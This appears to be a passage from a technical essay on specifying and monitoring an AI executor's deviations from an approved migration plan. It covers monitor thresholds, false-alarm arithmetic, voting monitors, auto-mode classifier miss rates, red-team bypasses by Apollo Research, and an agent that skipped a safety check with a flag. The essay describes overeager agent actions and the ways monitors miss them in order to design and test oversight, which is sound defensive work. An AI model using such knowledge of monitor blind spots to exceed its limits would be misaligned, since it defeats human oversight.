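| Trigger | A resolution advisory, and not a traffic advisory | The disk's own diagnostic software reports that it is failing |
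| Limit | The smallest change of path that satisfies the advisory | The executor may copy the backup, and nothing else, to one named spare server |
| Notice | The pilot tells the controller as soon as workload permits | The executor messages the approver and the monitor before it starts copying |
| Return | The pilot goes back to the clearance when the conflict is over, and says so | The executor resumes the migration after the second copy passes its test |
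| Review | The airline examines the event afterwards | Someone compares the disk's log with the executor's in the morning |

Without the limit, the executor could use a failing disk as a reason to send records anywhere. The requirement to return matters too, because an executor that finds a better server might otherwise keep using it all night.

The notice shouldn't depend entirely on the executor. The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report their descent, partly because the copilot was away from his seat and the radio frequency was busy, and the controller missed the message anyway. The BFU recommended developing equipment that sends resolution advisories to controllers automatically. In the migration, the disk's software should alert the monitor directly.

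The review should not rely on the executor's account either. IATA, the airlines' trade association, recommends regularly using recorded flight data to follow up resolution advisories. At Überlingen, the impact and fire destroyed the Boeing's TCAS computer, but investigators recovered much of its data from the Tupolev's computer, which had stored information about both aircraft.

### When the executor judges the trigger

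TCAS issues a resolution advisory automatically, based on the time it calculates until the two aircraft are closest. At high altitude, it does so when about 35 seconds remain. A reviewer can later check whether it issued one. An emergency is different because the pilot decides whether there is one.

Aviation can allow this because an aircraft can't stop in the air while someone considers a request. The pilot is also personally responsible for the flight and can lose a licence over a bad decision. eCFR's *§ 107.21 In-flight emergency* gives the same authority to the remote pilot of a small drone, who isn't on board but is still a person who has to answer for the decision.

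Unlike a pilot, an AI executor has no licence to lose, and it can usually stop and wait. It may also have a motive to find an emergency, for example when it is about to miss a 6 a.m. deadline. The rules for resolution advisories therefore suit an AI executor much better than the pilot's emergency authority does, provided the executor can't set off or alter the alarm.

Nobody can list every emergency, which is why the pilot's authority is so open-ended. An executor that can act only on listed triggers might let a flood destroy the records because the plan mentioned only failing disks. A narrow version of the pilot's authority seems reasonable. The executor may act on its own judgement only if waiting would cause serious harm, and only to pause the work, make an extra copy in a place the plan already names, or begin the safe stop. These actions do little damage if the executor is wrong about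 the emergency. The executor may not delete anything, send data outside the company or give itself new permissions.

### Excused deviation or no deviation

Once the executor has copied the backup to the spare server, the monitor has to classify the event. One view is that this was not a deviation, because the plan included the clause. Calling it a deviation could also make the executor less likely to act when it should. The TCAS manufacturer's guide similarly warned that pilots' fear of "later scrutiny by authorities" could delay their response and reduce the protection. If the copying counted as a deviation, a monitor told only to halt on deviation would also interrupt it.

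The other view is that the executor deviated but has an excuse. The event still counts as a deviation, so ten emergencies in a month will prompt someone to ask whether the plan is unrealistic or the trigger too loose. A reviewer can also withdraw the excuse if there was no emergency or the executor did more than the emergency required. If the log showed no deviation, the reviewer might have nothing to examine.

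The second view is stronger when the executor itself decided that the trigger had occurred, because otherwise it would be excusing its own deviation. In that case, the monitor should log "deviation, excuse not yet reviewed", let the permitted action finish, and leave a person to decide whether the excuse is valid. If independent software raised the alarm and the executor stayed within the clause, the monitor can record the action as conforming, as long as the notice is still sent. An amendment that the approver accepted beforehand needs neither label.

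## Setting tolerances between nuisance trips and missed deviations

The 10-knot margin that pilots get on an assigned speed is a tolerance, the largest departure people accept before calling it a deviation. Controllers would spend their time correcting harmless variations in speed if the margin were much narrower, but with a much wider one, aircraft could close up on each other before anyone corrected them.

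A monitor for an AI plan can halt when no deviation worth halting for has occurred (a nuisance trip), or fail to flag a deviation that has occurred (a missed deviation). Measured quantities such as cost need a tolerance, and so does suspicion. If a language model scores each command from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to deviate from the plan, someone has to choose the score at which the monitor acts.

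At a given setting, a monitor has a detection rate, which is the share of real deviations it flags, and a false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound steps it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a step raises both rates. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from flagging nothing to flagging everything. Setting a tolerance selects a point on this curve, so detecting more deviations at the same false-alarm rate requires a better monitor.

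### How false alarms add up

A false-alarm rate of 1% per step sounds good. But if the monitor halts the run at its first alarm, the chance that it halts a sound run of *n* steps is:

1 − (1 − false-alarm rate)^*n*

If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of sound steps and each flag halts the run, it will halt 45% of sound 60-step runs (1 − 0.99^60) and 98% of sound 400-command runs. To halt no more than 5% of sound 60-step runs, it could wrongly flag only about one sound step in 1,200. These figures assume that errors are independent. If the monitor always flags the same harmless command, it will halt fewer kinds of run, but it will halt those every time.

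Most alarms can be false even when the monitor is fairly accurate. Suppose 10 of an executor's 10,000 commands deviate from the plan, and the monitor flags 90% of deviations and 1% of compliant commands. It would then raise about 9 true alarms and 100 false ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 real deviations | 9 | 1 |
| 9,990 sound commands | about 100 | about 9,890 |

Only 9 of about 109 alarms, or 8%, are real. If 100 of the 10,000 commands were real deviations, 48% of alarms would be real. The same monitor can therefore look reliable with one executor and useless with another if the executors overstep at rates as different as those Qu and colleagues found.

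### When a halt is worth its cost

An 8% chance of being right may still justify a halt. Suppose a nuisance trip costs $50 and a missed deviation costs $10,000. If *p* is the probability that the executor has deviated, halting pays when:

*p* × $10,000 > (1 − *p*) × $50

This is true whenever *p* exceeds 50/10,050, or about 0.5%. An alarm's 8% chance of being real is well above that. Over the 10,000 commands, nuisance trips would cost about $5,000, and the monitor would prevent about $90,000 of damage.

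The costs change during the night, and the threshold should change with them. Before the migration's freeze, a halt costs the company very little. Once the freeze is on, a halt that ends the night's work might cost $2,000. That raises the threshold to 2,000/12,000, or 17%, so the same alarm no longer justifies a halt. If the deviation could instead destroy the customer records and cost $1 million, the threshold would fall to 0.2% even with the freeze on.

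These dollar figures are invented, and an approver's own estimates may not be much better. No language model can reliably tell a 0.3% chance of deviation from a 0.7% chance. The calculation still helps get the order of magnitude right, since many people would set the threshold near 50% without thinking about it. But it leaves out one harm of false alarms, which is that people stop taking alarms seriously.

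### Alarms that people stop answering

If the 10,000 commands take six hours, the monitor raises about 18 alarms an hour. EEMUA 191, a British guide to industrial alarm systems, rates an average of six an hour as very likely to be acceptable and more than 60 as very likely to be unacceptable. The American standard ISA-18.2 also aims for about six an hour and treats twelve as the most an operator can manage. Those targets are for operators at a control panel whose job is to respond to alarms, and an approver who is asleep will tolerate far fewer.

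Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2003), in *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, describe monitoring software for army units and teams of robots. They expected users to soon ignore an assistant that raised an alert for every possible problem, and they cite a study of a children's intensive care unit in which 86% of alarms were false. Their software estimates each alert's value to the user before raising it. Domain experts judged fewer than 10% of its alerts unwanted.

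They also ran into cascades, in which a unit that is falling further behind schedule sets off one alert after another. For the migration, the monitor could report once that the copying is behind schedule, and again only when the forecast finish passes the next limit.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides more recent evidence from a coding agent. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and approve its commands. In each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Tiredness may explain part of the drop, and testers in a practice environment had less to lose than they would with their own code. Even so, a monitor that relies on a person to confirm each alarm will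 probably miss many deviations if the alarms are frequent.

Claude Code's users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents. Some of the plan rejections are probably matters of taste, but people seem to read the plans. That is a reason to raise the important questions when users approve the plan, and to interrupt them later only for questions that couldn't be settled then.

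### Spurious trips and voting

Chemical plants have automatic systems that shut a process down when, for example, the pressure gets too high. Engineers call a shutdown without a real hazard a spurious trip. IEC 61511, the international standard for these safety instrumented systems, requires the specification of each safety function to state both the highest acceptable rate of spurious trips and how reliably the function must work when needed. Spurious trips interrupt production, and restarting a plant is one of the more dangerous tasks for its operators.

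A common remedy is to install three sensors and shut down only if two of them agree. Suppose three monitors each have a false-alarm rate *f* of 1% and miss 10% of deviations, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least two of them raise a false alarm on the same step is:

3*f*²(1 − *f*) + *f*³ = 0.000298, or about 0.03%

The same formula with 10% in place of 1% gives the chance that at least two miss a deviation, which is 2.8%.

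| Rule for halting | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 1% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 3.0% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 27.1% |

With three monitors, two-of-three voting reduces both nuisance trips and missed deviations, so it is better than moving the threshold on a single monitor. The other two rules, one-of-three and three-of-three, each reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

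But the errors are seldom independent. Three pressure sensors on one pipe can all freeze on the same night, and three copies of one language model are likely to share any misreading of "leftover files". The next table shows two-of-three voting when some of each monitor's errors come from a cause shared by all three.

| Share of errors with a common cause | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 2.8% |
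| 10% | 0.12% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 0.51% | 5.8% |
| All | 1% | 10% |

If a tenth of the errors share a common cause, false alarms are four times as frequent as they would be if all errors were independent. Process engineers therefore allow for common causes in their reliability estimates.

Using different model versions from one developer may not help much. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models as code reviewers and used other Claude 5.5 models to classify the reviews. It lists this as a weakness because language models can favour outputs that resemble their own. For the migration, a better trio would be a fixed rule that blocks any command touching the backup file, a program that reads the database's log, and a language model that compares the executor's commands with the plan. These have different inputs and fail for different reasons. But they would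 also detect different things, so the author would need to let the fixed rule halt the deletion by itself.

### Ariane 5 flight VA241

On 25 January 2018, an Ariane 5 rocket carrying two communications satellites launched from French Guiana and flew about 20 degrees too far south. Nobody destroyed it, and it went on to put both satellites into orbit.

According to ESA's *Action plan approved for next Ariane 5 launches* (2018), the inquiry traced the error to the alignment of the rocket's two inertial units, which track its orientation. Both were set to the usual 90 degrees instead of the 70 this mission needed. Seradata's *Arianespace knows cause of Ariane 5 flight deviation* (2018) explains that the mission needed the unusual setting because one satellite had to leave the rocket at a right angle to its direction of travel. The simulator test before launch didn't cover this parameter. Having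 two inertial units protects a rocket if one fails, but comparing them wouldn't have revealed this error because both had the same wrong value.

The French space agency, CNES, is responsible for safety at the launch site. Before each flight, its independent safety team defines a corridor around the planned path. If a rocket deviates dangerously, the agency's rule is to destroy it before it can leave the corridor and endanger people. Local people wanted to know why the agency hadn't destroyed the rocket when it passed close to the town of Kourou.

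The inquiry's published findings explain the wrong heading and recommend better checks, but they don't explain the decision to let the flight continue. The research minister, Frédérique Vidal, gave the official answer in an exchange recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Fiabilité du lanceur Ariane*. She said the rocket had come closer to Kourou than on earlier launches but had not flown over it, and that it was working perfectly and so had never endangered residents. Spaceflight Now's *Investigators say erroneous navigation input led Ariane 5 rocket off course* (2018) adds that safety officials were still receiving the rocket's data at that point and that its engines were normal. The journalist Peter de Selding reported a fuller reason from industry officials, who said falling debris would have been more dangerous to people nearby than letting the rocket go on.

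Vidal's argument is incomplete because a rocket that is working perfectly can still fail a few seconds later, and there is less room for a failure when it is nearer the town. The reasoning de Selding reported is sounder because it compares the danger of continuing with the danger of stopping. Neither argument depends on how far the rocket was from its planned path. For the satellites' owners, 20 degrees was a very large error. The rocket left the satellites in an orbit tilted 20.6 degrees from the equator instead of the planned 3, and the operator SES expected to need about four extra months to move its satellite into place. If the tolerance for destroying the rocket had been a few degrees, the owners would have lost both satellites, and debris might have come down near the town.

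A plan therefore needs a separate tolerance for each consequence that a deviation can trigger. The company may consider a migration that is three hours late a failure, but lateness alone is a poor reason to stop the copying when it is 95% complete.

The flight also exposed a weakness in the monitoring. Engineers at the launch site lost contact after about nine and a half minutes, when the rocket flew out of range of an antenna. Stations in Brazil, Ascension Island, Gabon and Kenya never found it because they were pointed where it should have been. A monitor that watches only the two databases named in the migration plan would similarly miss an executor's work on a third.

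### Error rates of Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode is probably the most widely used monitor of this kind for AI agents, and it has been tested more than most. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave error rates for its two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the classifier checks it again in the second stage, reasoning before it decides.

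| | Sound actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The two rows are in effect two points on one ROC curve. If the first flag halted the run, the fast filter alone would stop more than 99% of sound 60-step runs, and the two stages together would stop 21%.

With the earlier figures of $50 and $10,000, the better choice depends on how common dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, errors cost an average of $4.91 per action with the fast filter and $1.90 with the two stages. The fast filter becomes cheaper once more than about one action in 260 is dangerous. If one in 20 is, which might be true of commands that delete data, errors cost about $37 per action with the fast filter and $85 with the two stages.

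The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, which Anthropic collected from its employees' sessions. A sample that small is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

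Other tests give very different figures.

| Test | Bad actions missed | Sound actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% | Not given |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, before and after Anthropic strengthened the classifier | 12%, then 7% | Not given |
| Stress test with vague requests | 81.0% | 19.8% |

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the stress test, which used 128 versions of four system-administration tasks, such as deleting old branches and restarting a service. The prompts varied in how specific they were, how much an error could affect and how risky the setting was. The test produced 253 actions, of which 142 went beyond the request. Auto mode blocked 27 of those 142 and 22 of the 111 sound actions.

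Part of the difference is by design. Auto mode lets the agent edit files within the project without consulting the classifier, because the user can review those edits later. BestHub's figures imply that the classifier never saw 51 of the 115 missed actions. It still missed 70.3% of the actions that did reach it. The prompts were also deliberately vague, so it was often debatable whether an action went too far. Another Claude model made most of those judgements, and people checked them. An approved plan with a precise deletion step should do better than these requests, but one that says only "clean up leftover files" might not.

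*Ajar* (2026) fed candidate actions to Claude Code through the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and recorded auto mode's verdicts. When the same instruction was in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call presented to it. Users mostly want their words treated as authorisation. But if the executor wrote the plan and the user pasted it back as an instruction, a loose clause in it might count as consent.

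Anthropic's claim that auto mode is safer than manual approval is also based on sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users may choose manual approval for riskier work, which would produce the same gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, such as the migration.

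In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer's team reports that about 10% of its sessions included a blocked action. The article presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but it is weak evidence because, with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would produce that figure if sessions averaged 26 actions.

None of these tests measured deviation from an approved plan. Auto mode would probably not flag anything in run 2, because the problem there is a command the executor never ran.

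### More than one threshold

The comparison between the fast filter and the two stages suggests using both. The monitor can run the lenient setting for most of the migration and the strict one before the switch and before every deletion. An extra question at these points takes a few minutes, and the executor reaches them only a few times a night, so false alarms are unlikely to add up.

When a measurement is noisy, the monitor can wait for several bad readings in a row before raising an alarm. If a reading of free disk space is falsely low 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, three readings in a row will all be falsely low about one time in a million. With a reading every minute, waiting for three delays a genuine alarm by two minutes. It can also miss real problems, because a shortage that shows up in 90% of readings will show up in all three of a given set only 73% of the time.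 The alarm should clear only when the reading is well within the limit, or a value that hovers around the limit will set it off repeatedly.

Warning bands, like the ones for the migration's time and cost, also work for suspicion. Below the lower threshold, the monitor logs the action. Between the two thresholds, it pauses the executor and asks whether to continue. Above the upper threshold, it starts the safe stop without waiting for an answer.

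That upper threshold should usually be very high. Suppose a pause costs $50, abandoning the night's work costs $2,000, and the approver can tell whether a deviation is real. Pausing costs $50, plus another $2,000 if the deviation is real and the approver abandons the work. On average, this is cheaper than abandoning the work immediately unless the monitor's estimated probability of a real deviation is above 97.5%. The calculation changes if nobody answers, because an executor that stays paused until morning loses the night's work anyway.

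When auto mode blocks an action, it normally lets the agent continue, giving it the reason and telling it to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it hands the decision to the user. If false alarms were independent, fewer than one sound 60-step run in 100,000 would reach three in a row. But an agent that has just had a harmless command refused will probably try something similar, so the true figure must be higher. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares approval systems in a test environment that also reverses whatever a blocked command had already changed, which makes a false alarm even less disruptive. An email or a payment can't be reversed this way.

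When nobody is present to answer, Anthropic has Claude Code end the process after those three or 20 blocks. This is reasonable for a coding task, because the files stay as they are until someone returns. In the migration, ending the process could leave the freeze on. Forced termination also performed poorly in Elkoussy and Perez's experiment.

A halt can prolong the harm that triggered it. Suppose the executor has temporarily made the backup file public. If the monitor then freezes the executor, the file stays public until someone else makes it private. The safe stop should therefore include closing anything the executor has opened.

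## Writing and testing the definition for one plan

The migration plan needs a deviation clause that the approver can read in a few minutes, and a version of it that the monitor can check line by line. The approver accepts this text along with the eight steps:

> The executor moves the 40,000 customer records so that the application runs on the new database by 6 a.m. and the company can undo the move for seven days. It freezes writes to the old database before backing up or copying, and keeps the freeze on until the switch. It may switch the application only if the backup has passed a restore test and the checksums match after the last copy. It cleans up last. Other steps may happen in any workable order, by any method within these limits. At the end, the application uses the new database, which holds all the records and no unplanned tables, and the backup still exists. If the old database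 has gained or lost a table since approval, the executor stops and asks. The executor may change only the new database, the freeze and the application's database setting. It may delete only temporary files created during this run, and never the backup. It may send customer records only to the new database and the backup server. It may use up to eight hours and $400. If the copy tool fails, the executor may use its own script after a successful trial on 1,000 records. If the backup disk gives a failure warning, the executor may copy the backup to the named spare server after telling the approver. The executor asks before it changes, deletes or sends anything that this text doesn't cover, and before any action that fits the text but defeats its purpose. If nobody answers within an hour, it leaves the item alone, or makes the safe stop if the work can't continue. The approver settles disputes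 about the wording.

The monitor's version adds the exact checks. If the two versions conflict, the plain one governs, because the approver read it.

| Entry | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | On before the backup and the copying, and until the switch | A customer's edit could be lost |
| Backup test | A restore succeeds before the switch | An untested backup may be useless |
| Comparison | Checksums match after the last copy and before the switch | The switch relies on this evidence |
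| End state | Application on the new database, 40,000 records, planned tables only, backup present | Correct steps can still give a wrong result |
| Table list | Same as at approval, checked before the freeze and before the switch | Other teams can change the old database |
| Other assumptions | No other writers before the freeze, enough space before the backup, approval still in force before each change | The approver relied on them |
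| Changes and sending | Only the places named in the text | Mistakes stay inside the migration |
| Deletions | Only this run's temporary files, after the switch | Nobody can undo a deletion |
| Time and cost | Warnings at 6.5 hours and $300, limits at 8 hours and $400 | Staff start at 6 a.m., and a manager must approve more money |
| Replacement script | Writes only to the new database, after 1,000 trial records match | A broken tool needn't waste the night |
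| Failing disk | The disk's own software raises the alarm, and the backup goes to one named server | The approver may be asleep |
| Silence | Ask, then leave the item alone or make the safe stop | No text covers everything |
| Tolerances | Three low readings of disk space in a row, and the strict monitor setting before the switch and each deletion | Readings are noisy, and errors cost most at those points |
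| Minor deviations | Log and remind | They can't plausibly do harm |
| Major deviations | Block the next step until someone corrects the problem or the approver decides, otherwise make the safe stop | Someone can still put them right |
| Critical deviations | Revoke the executor's credentials, after which the monitor makes the safe stop | The executor can no longer be trusted with it |
| Disputes | The approver rules and the monitor records the ruling. A halt outranks "continue", and limits survive amendments unless the approver removes them | The executor shouldn't rule on its own permissions |

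### The five runs under the clause

| Run | Entry that fires | Earliest moment | Grade | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: tables created first | None | Never | None | Log it |
| 2: backup test skipped | Backup test | The command to switch | Major | Block the switch until the test passes |
| 3: backup deleted | Deletions | The command to delete | Major, or critical if the executor tries another route | Block the deletion |
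| 4: own script | Replacement script, if the executor skipped the trial | The start of the full copy | Major | Block the copy until the trial succeeds |
| 4: nine hours and $520 | Time and cost | $300, after about five hours and ten minutes | None for a warning | Message the approver, and start the safe stop if an hour passes without an answer |
| 5: another team's table | Table list | Before the freeze | None, since the executor isn't at fault | Don't start, and ask the approver |

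The times assume that the monitor checks commands before they run. A monitor that reads the log afterwards would catch run 3 only after the backup was gone, and the grade would then be critical. Run 4 gets no grade for time or cost because the monitor acts before either limit is reached.

### A case the clause handles badly

Suppose a migration spends $50 an hour. It reaches the $300 warning at 4 a.m., and the approver sleeps through the message. At 5 a.m. the monitor has to start the safe stop. By then the backup has passed its test and all the records are in the new database. Only the comparison and the switch remain, which would take another 15 minutes and cost about $12. The safe stop takes up to half an hour and could cost $25. The company would pay more to abandon the work than to finish it, and would then have to repeat the whole migration.

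The clause needs this amendment:

When only time or cost has triggered the safe stop, the executor may finish the comparison and the switch instead of stopping, and leave the clean-up until morning. It may do this only if the backup has already passed its test and the monitor forecasts that the work, plus a safe stop if the switch fails, will stay within both limits.

In this example, if the executor finished, failed at the switch and then stopped, the total would reach about $387 by 5:45 a.m., so it may go ahead. The monitor makes the forecast because an executor close to finishing has a reason to make an optimistic one.

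### Whether readers agree

To test whether the wording is clear, the author gives the clause and about 50 logged runs to two people who did not help write it. For each run, they decide separately whether it deviates, which entry it triggers and what grade it gets.

The share of runs on which they agree is a misleading measure, because readers who are only guessing will sometimes agree too. McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, credits this point to the statistician Jacob Cohen, whose kappa corrects for it:

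κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the share of cases on which the readers agreed. *P*ₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each had kept their number of flags but assigned them to cases at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

When two people rechecked 50 runs for Qu and colleagues, one flagged 15 and the other 19, and they agreed on 44. That implies this breakdown:

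| | Reader 2 flagged it | Reader 2 didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 flagged it | 14 | 1 |
| Reader 1 didn't | 5 | 30 |

*P*ₒ is 44/50, or 0.88. *P*ₑ is 0.30 × 0.38 + 0.70 × 0.62, or 0.548. Kappa is therefore 0.332/0.452, or 0.73. That is "moderate" on McHugh's scale, which *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* sets out, and "strong" starts at 0.80. Both readers had also seen the automatic checker's verdict, which may have made their answers more alike, so the migration's readers shouldn't see the monitor's verdict.

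When deviations are rare, kappa can be low even if two readers agree on most runs. Suppose each reader flags two runs out of 100, but not the same two. They agree on 96% of the runs, yet kappa is −0.02. Do and colleagues had this problem with language models as judges. Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human readers on whether an agent had read the right files, but −0.02 on wasted resources, which agents seldom caused. Do and colleagues attribute such scores largely to the rarity of violations. That is fair, but the two readers in the example didn't agree on a single deviation, which matters to anyone relying on their judgments. The definition's author should use a test set in which perhaps half the runs deviate, and report how many runs both readers flagged.

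A vague definition can bring agreement close to chance. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) gave three people the same instructions for deciding when to interrupt a programming agent, with criteria such as whether its work "looks problematic". They flagged 8, 6 and 15 of its 56 actions, and no action was flagged by all three. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle three readers, was 0.047. One of the three had first flagged 53 actions and had to start again after a clearer briefing. This was a single run, so the exact alpha means little.

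Briefing readers can greatly increase their agreement. In *Effect of standardized training*, pairs of inexperienced readers used a standard tool to judge the risk of bias in medical trials. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.00 and 0.38 after minimal training and between 0.93 and 1.00 after standardized training. Briefing the readers who test a deviation clause can therefore hide gaps in its wording, and the monitor will receive only the text. If the author has to explain to the readers that "temporary files" includes the copy tool's export, the explanation belongs in the clause.

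Low agreement on one entry shows the author where to edit. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people sorted 536 failed agent runs into categories. They agreed least on repeated or stalled progress (kappa 0.374), so the researchers wrote an explicit rule for that category. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), four language models label runs that weren't used to draft the categories. If their average kappa is below 0.75, the system edits the categories and tries again. People are better readers for the migration, because models may all misread an entry in the same way.

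The clause's grades and required steps deserve extra test cases. In *Discrepancy review*, reviewers compared research papers with plans registered in advance, and agreed poorly on whether discrepancies were negligible, minor or major. Required steps need the extra cases because people seem to find procedures harder to judge than results. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) found lower agreement with human labels on an agent's process than on its outcome in all three settings it compared.

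### Pairs that differ in one detail

Readers and a monitor can agree for poor reasons. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) had three people decide whether an agent should act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse in 156 short scenarios. All three agreed on only 79. Pochampally then wrote a crude rule that searched for risky words and for phrases about missing information. The rule matched the readers' majority more often than eight of the ten language models tested did.

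But the crude rule's high agreement didn't show that it responded to anything important. The set included 48 pairs of scenarios designed to differ in one feature, such as whether the agent moved a file to the trash or deleted it permanently. The rule changed its decision in only 9 of those pairs (19%), while the models changed theirs in 46–71%.

The migration's author can write similar pairs:

| One version | Other version | Should the verdict change? |
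|---|---|---|
| The executor deletes the copy tool's export file | It deletes the backup | Yes |
| The restore test passes before the switch | The test runs before the switch and fails | Yes |
| Another team added a table before approval | It added the table afterwards | Yes |
| The executor creates the tables after the freeze | It creates them before the freeze | No |

Someone else should check the pairs. Of Pochampally's 24 pairs about stakes and reversibility, 13 turned out to change something else as well.

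A monitor may do much better with this clause, which spells out its rules, than with "halt on deviation". When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit rules, they applied them with 97–100% accuracy.

### Replaying old logs

To count false halts, the author runs the monitor over logs of earlier migrations that ended well, and someone examines each halt. Suppose the monitor halts 6 of 40 runs. Two of those had real problems that nobody had noticed, and the other four were sound. The monitor falsely halted 10% of the runs, although with so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 23%.

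Anthropic tested auto mode in a similar way on 10,000 of its employees' tool calls. The migration's author should count false alarms per run as well as per command, because a run with many commands has more chances to trigger one.

A replay can't show what would have happened after the first halt, because a live executor would have received the refusal and done something else. Old logs also rarely contain the facts behind the approver's assumptions, such as which tables existed that night. The company needs rehearsals on a copy of the databases to test the entries that depend on those assumptions.

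### Planting known deviations

To count the deviations the monitor misses, someone other than the author plants some in rehearsals and checks whether the monitor catches them. The planted deviations should vary. For example, the agent could delete the backup with a command, run a script that contains that command, or save an empty file over the backup. Real incidents are a good source of ideas. Anthropic's internal log includes an agent that retried a failed deployment with a flag that skipped the safety check. A planted run could use a similar flag to skip the backup test, so that the test command appears in the log even though the backup was never tested.

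Suppose the monitor catches all of *n* planted deviations. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for the highest miss rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 59 deviations, the limit is 4.95%. A monitor that missed 5% of deviations would have less than a 5% chance of catching 59 in a row. Quality Digest gives the same sample size for factories that want 95% confidence that at least 95% of their products are sound. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives a shortcut called the "rule of three", in which the limit for *n* deviations is about 3/*n*.

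One miss in 59 raises the limit to about 7.8%, and the author would need 93 cases with no more than one miss to bring it back below 5%. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes 299 cases without a miss. A program can generate that many, but 59 near-identical delete commands provide closer to one case's worth of evidence than 59.

The result also applies only to the kind of deviation planted, so catching 59 attempts to delete the backup doesn't show how often skipped tests would be caught. In Anthropic's tests, auto mode missed real overeager actions about three times as often as synthetic attempts at data theft.

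The author should keep some planted cases unseen until the clause is finished. After the safety company Apollo Research showed Anthropic how to get past auto mode, Anthropic strengthened the classifier and Apollo tested it again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. So after any amendment, including the one for nearly finished migrations, the author should rerun all the tests, not only those that prompted the change.

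### Making sure a test can tell good behaviour from bad

A planted case is useless if every executor fails it, or if none could. Before Qu and colleagues admitted a scenario to their benchmark, they compared three scripted ways of doing the task: cautious, moderate and overeager. Each scenario had traps, meaning forbidden actions that a program could detect. If *T* is the set of traps that a script sets off, they required:

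*T*(cautious) ⊆ *T*(moderate) ⊆ *T*(overeager), and *T*(cautious) ≠ *T*(overeager)

The moderate script had to set off every trap that the cautious script did. The overeager script had to set off every trap that the moderate script did, including at least one trap that the cautious script didn't. The task had to be possible to complete without setting off any trap.

In one scenario, the agent had to tidy a folder. The cautious script removed only temporary and cache files and set off no traps. The moderate script also deleted an old database file and set off one trap. The overeager script deleted two whole folders and set off two, so the scenario qualified.

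It is unclear how much the check helped. Qu and colleagues accepted 500 of 505 candidates and rejected the other five as duplicates, so comparing the scripts excluded none. Their scenarios came from expert-designed examples, which may already have separated careful agents from careless ones. Someone writing test cases for the first time will probably need the check more.

For the clean-up step, the cautious script could delete the copy tool's temporary files and list the rest. The moderate one would also delete the night's logs, and the overeager one would delete the backup too. The clause should flag nothing in the cautious script, the log deletion in the moderate one, and both the log and backup deletions in the overeager one.

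Qu and colleagues admitted a run only if its log was complete, because a checker can't flag an unrecorded action. Coding agents also read and edit files with built-in tools that never use the shell, so the researchers recorded each agent's event stream as well as its shell commands, and compared snapshots of the files from before and after the run.

Some types of overstepping never produced a flag, and Qu and colleagues suspect this was partly because agents wrote to places the logs didn't cover, such as a remote service. One trap also went off by mistake because the record of the files after a run was empty. The migration's author should therefore list every way the executor could delete or send something, try each one, and confirm that it appears in the log before counting any misses.

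### Signs that the definition is failing in use

Frequent overrides suggest that the clause forbids ordinary work, or that the approver has stopped reading. Overrides may also take the form of standing permissions or bypassed checks. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule to let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The company running the plan should count these exceptions along with the halts that the approver dismisses. If the approver has dismissed the same kind of halt on five nights, the author should either permit the action or explain in the clause why it is dangerous.

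A phrase that people keep disputing needs new wording. The monitor already records the approver's rulings, so someone can sort them by entry each month. Three rulings on what counts as a temporary file are enough to justify adding examples to that entry.

A complete lack of alarms can be a warning sign, because the executor may have changed or the monitor may no longer be receiving the log. If the monitor falsely halted 10% of sound runs in the replay, it has only about a 4% chance of raising no alarms in 30 sound runs. The company can test whether the monitor still works by having someone try to delete a decoy backup one night each month, without telling the monitor's operators the date in advance.
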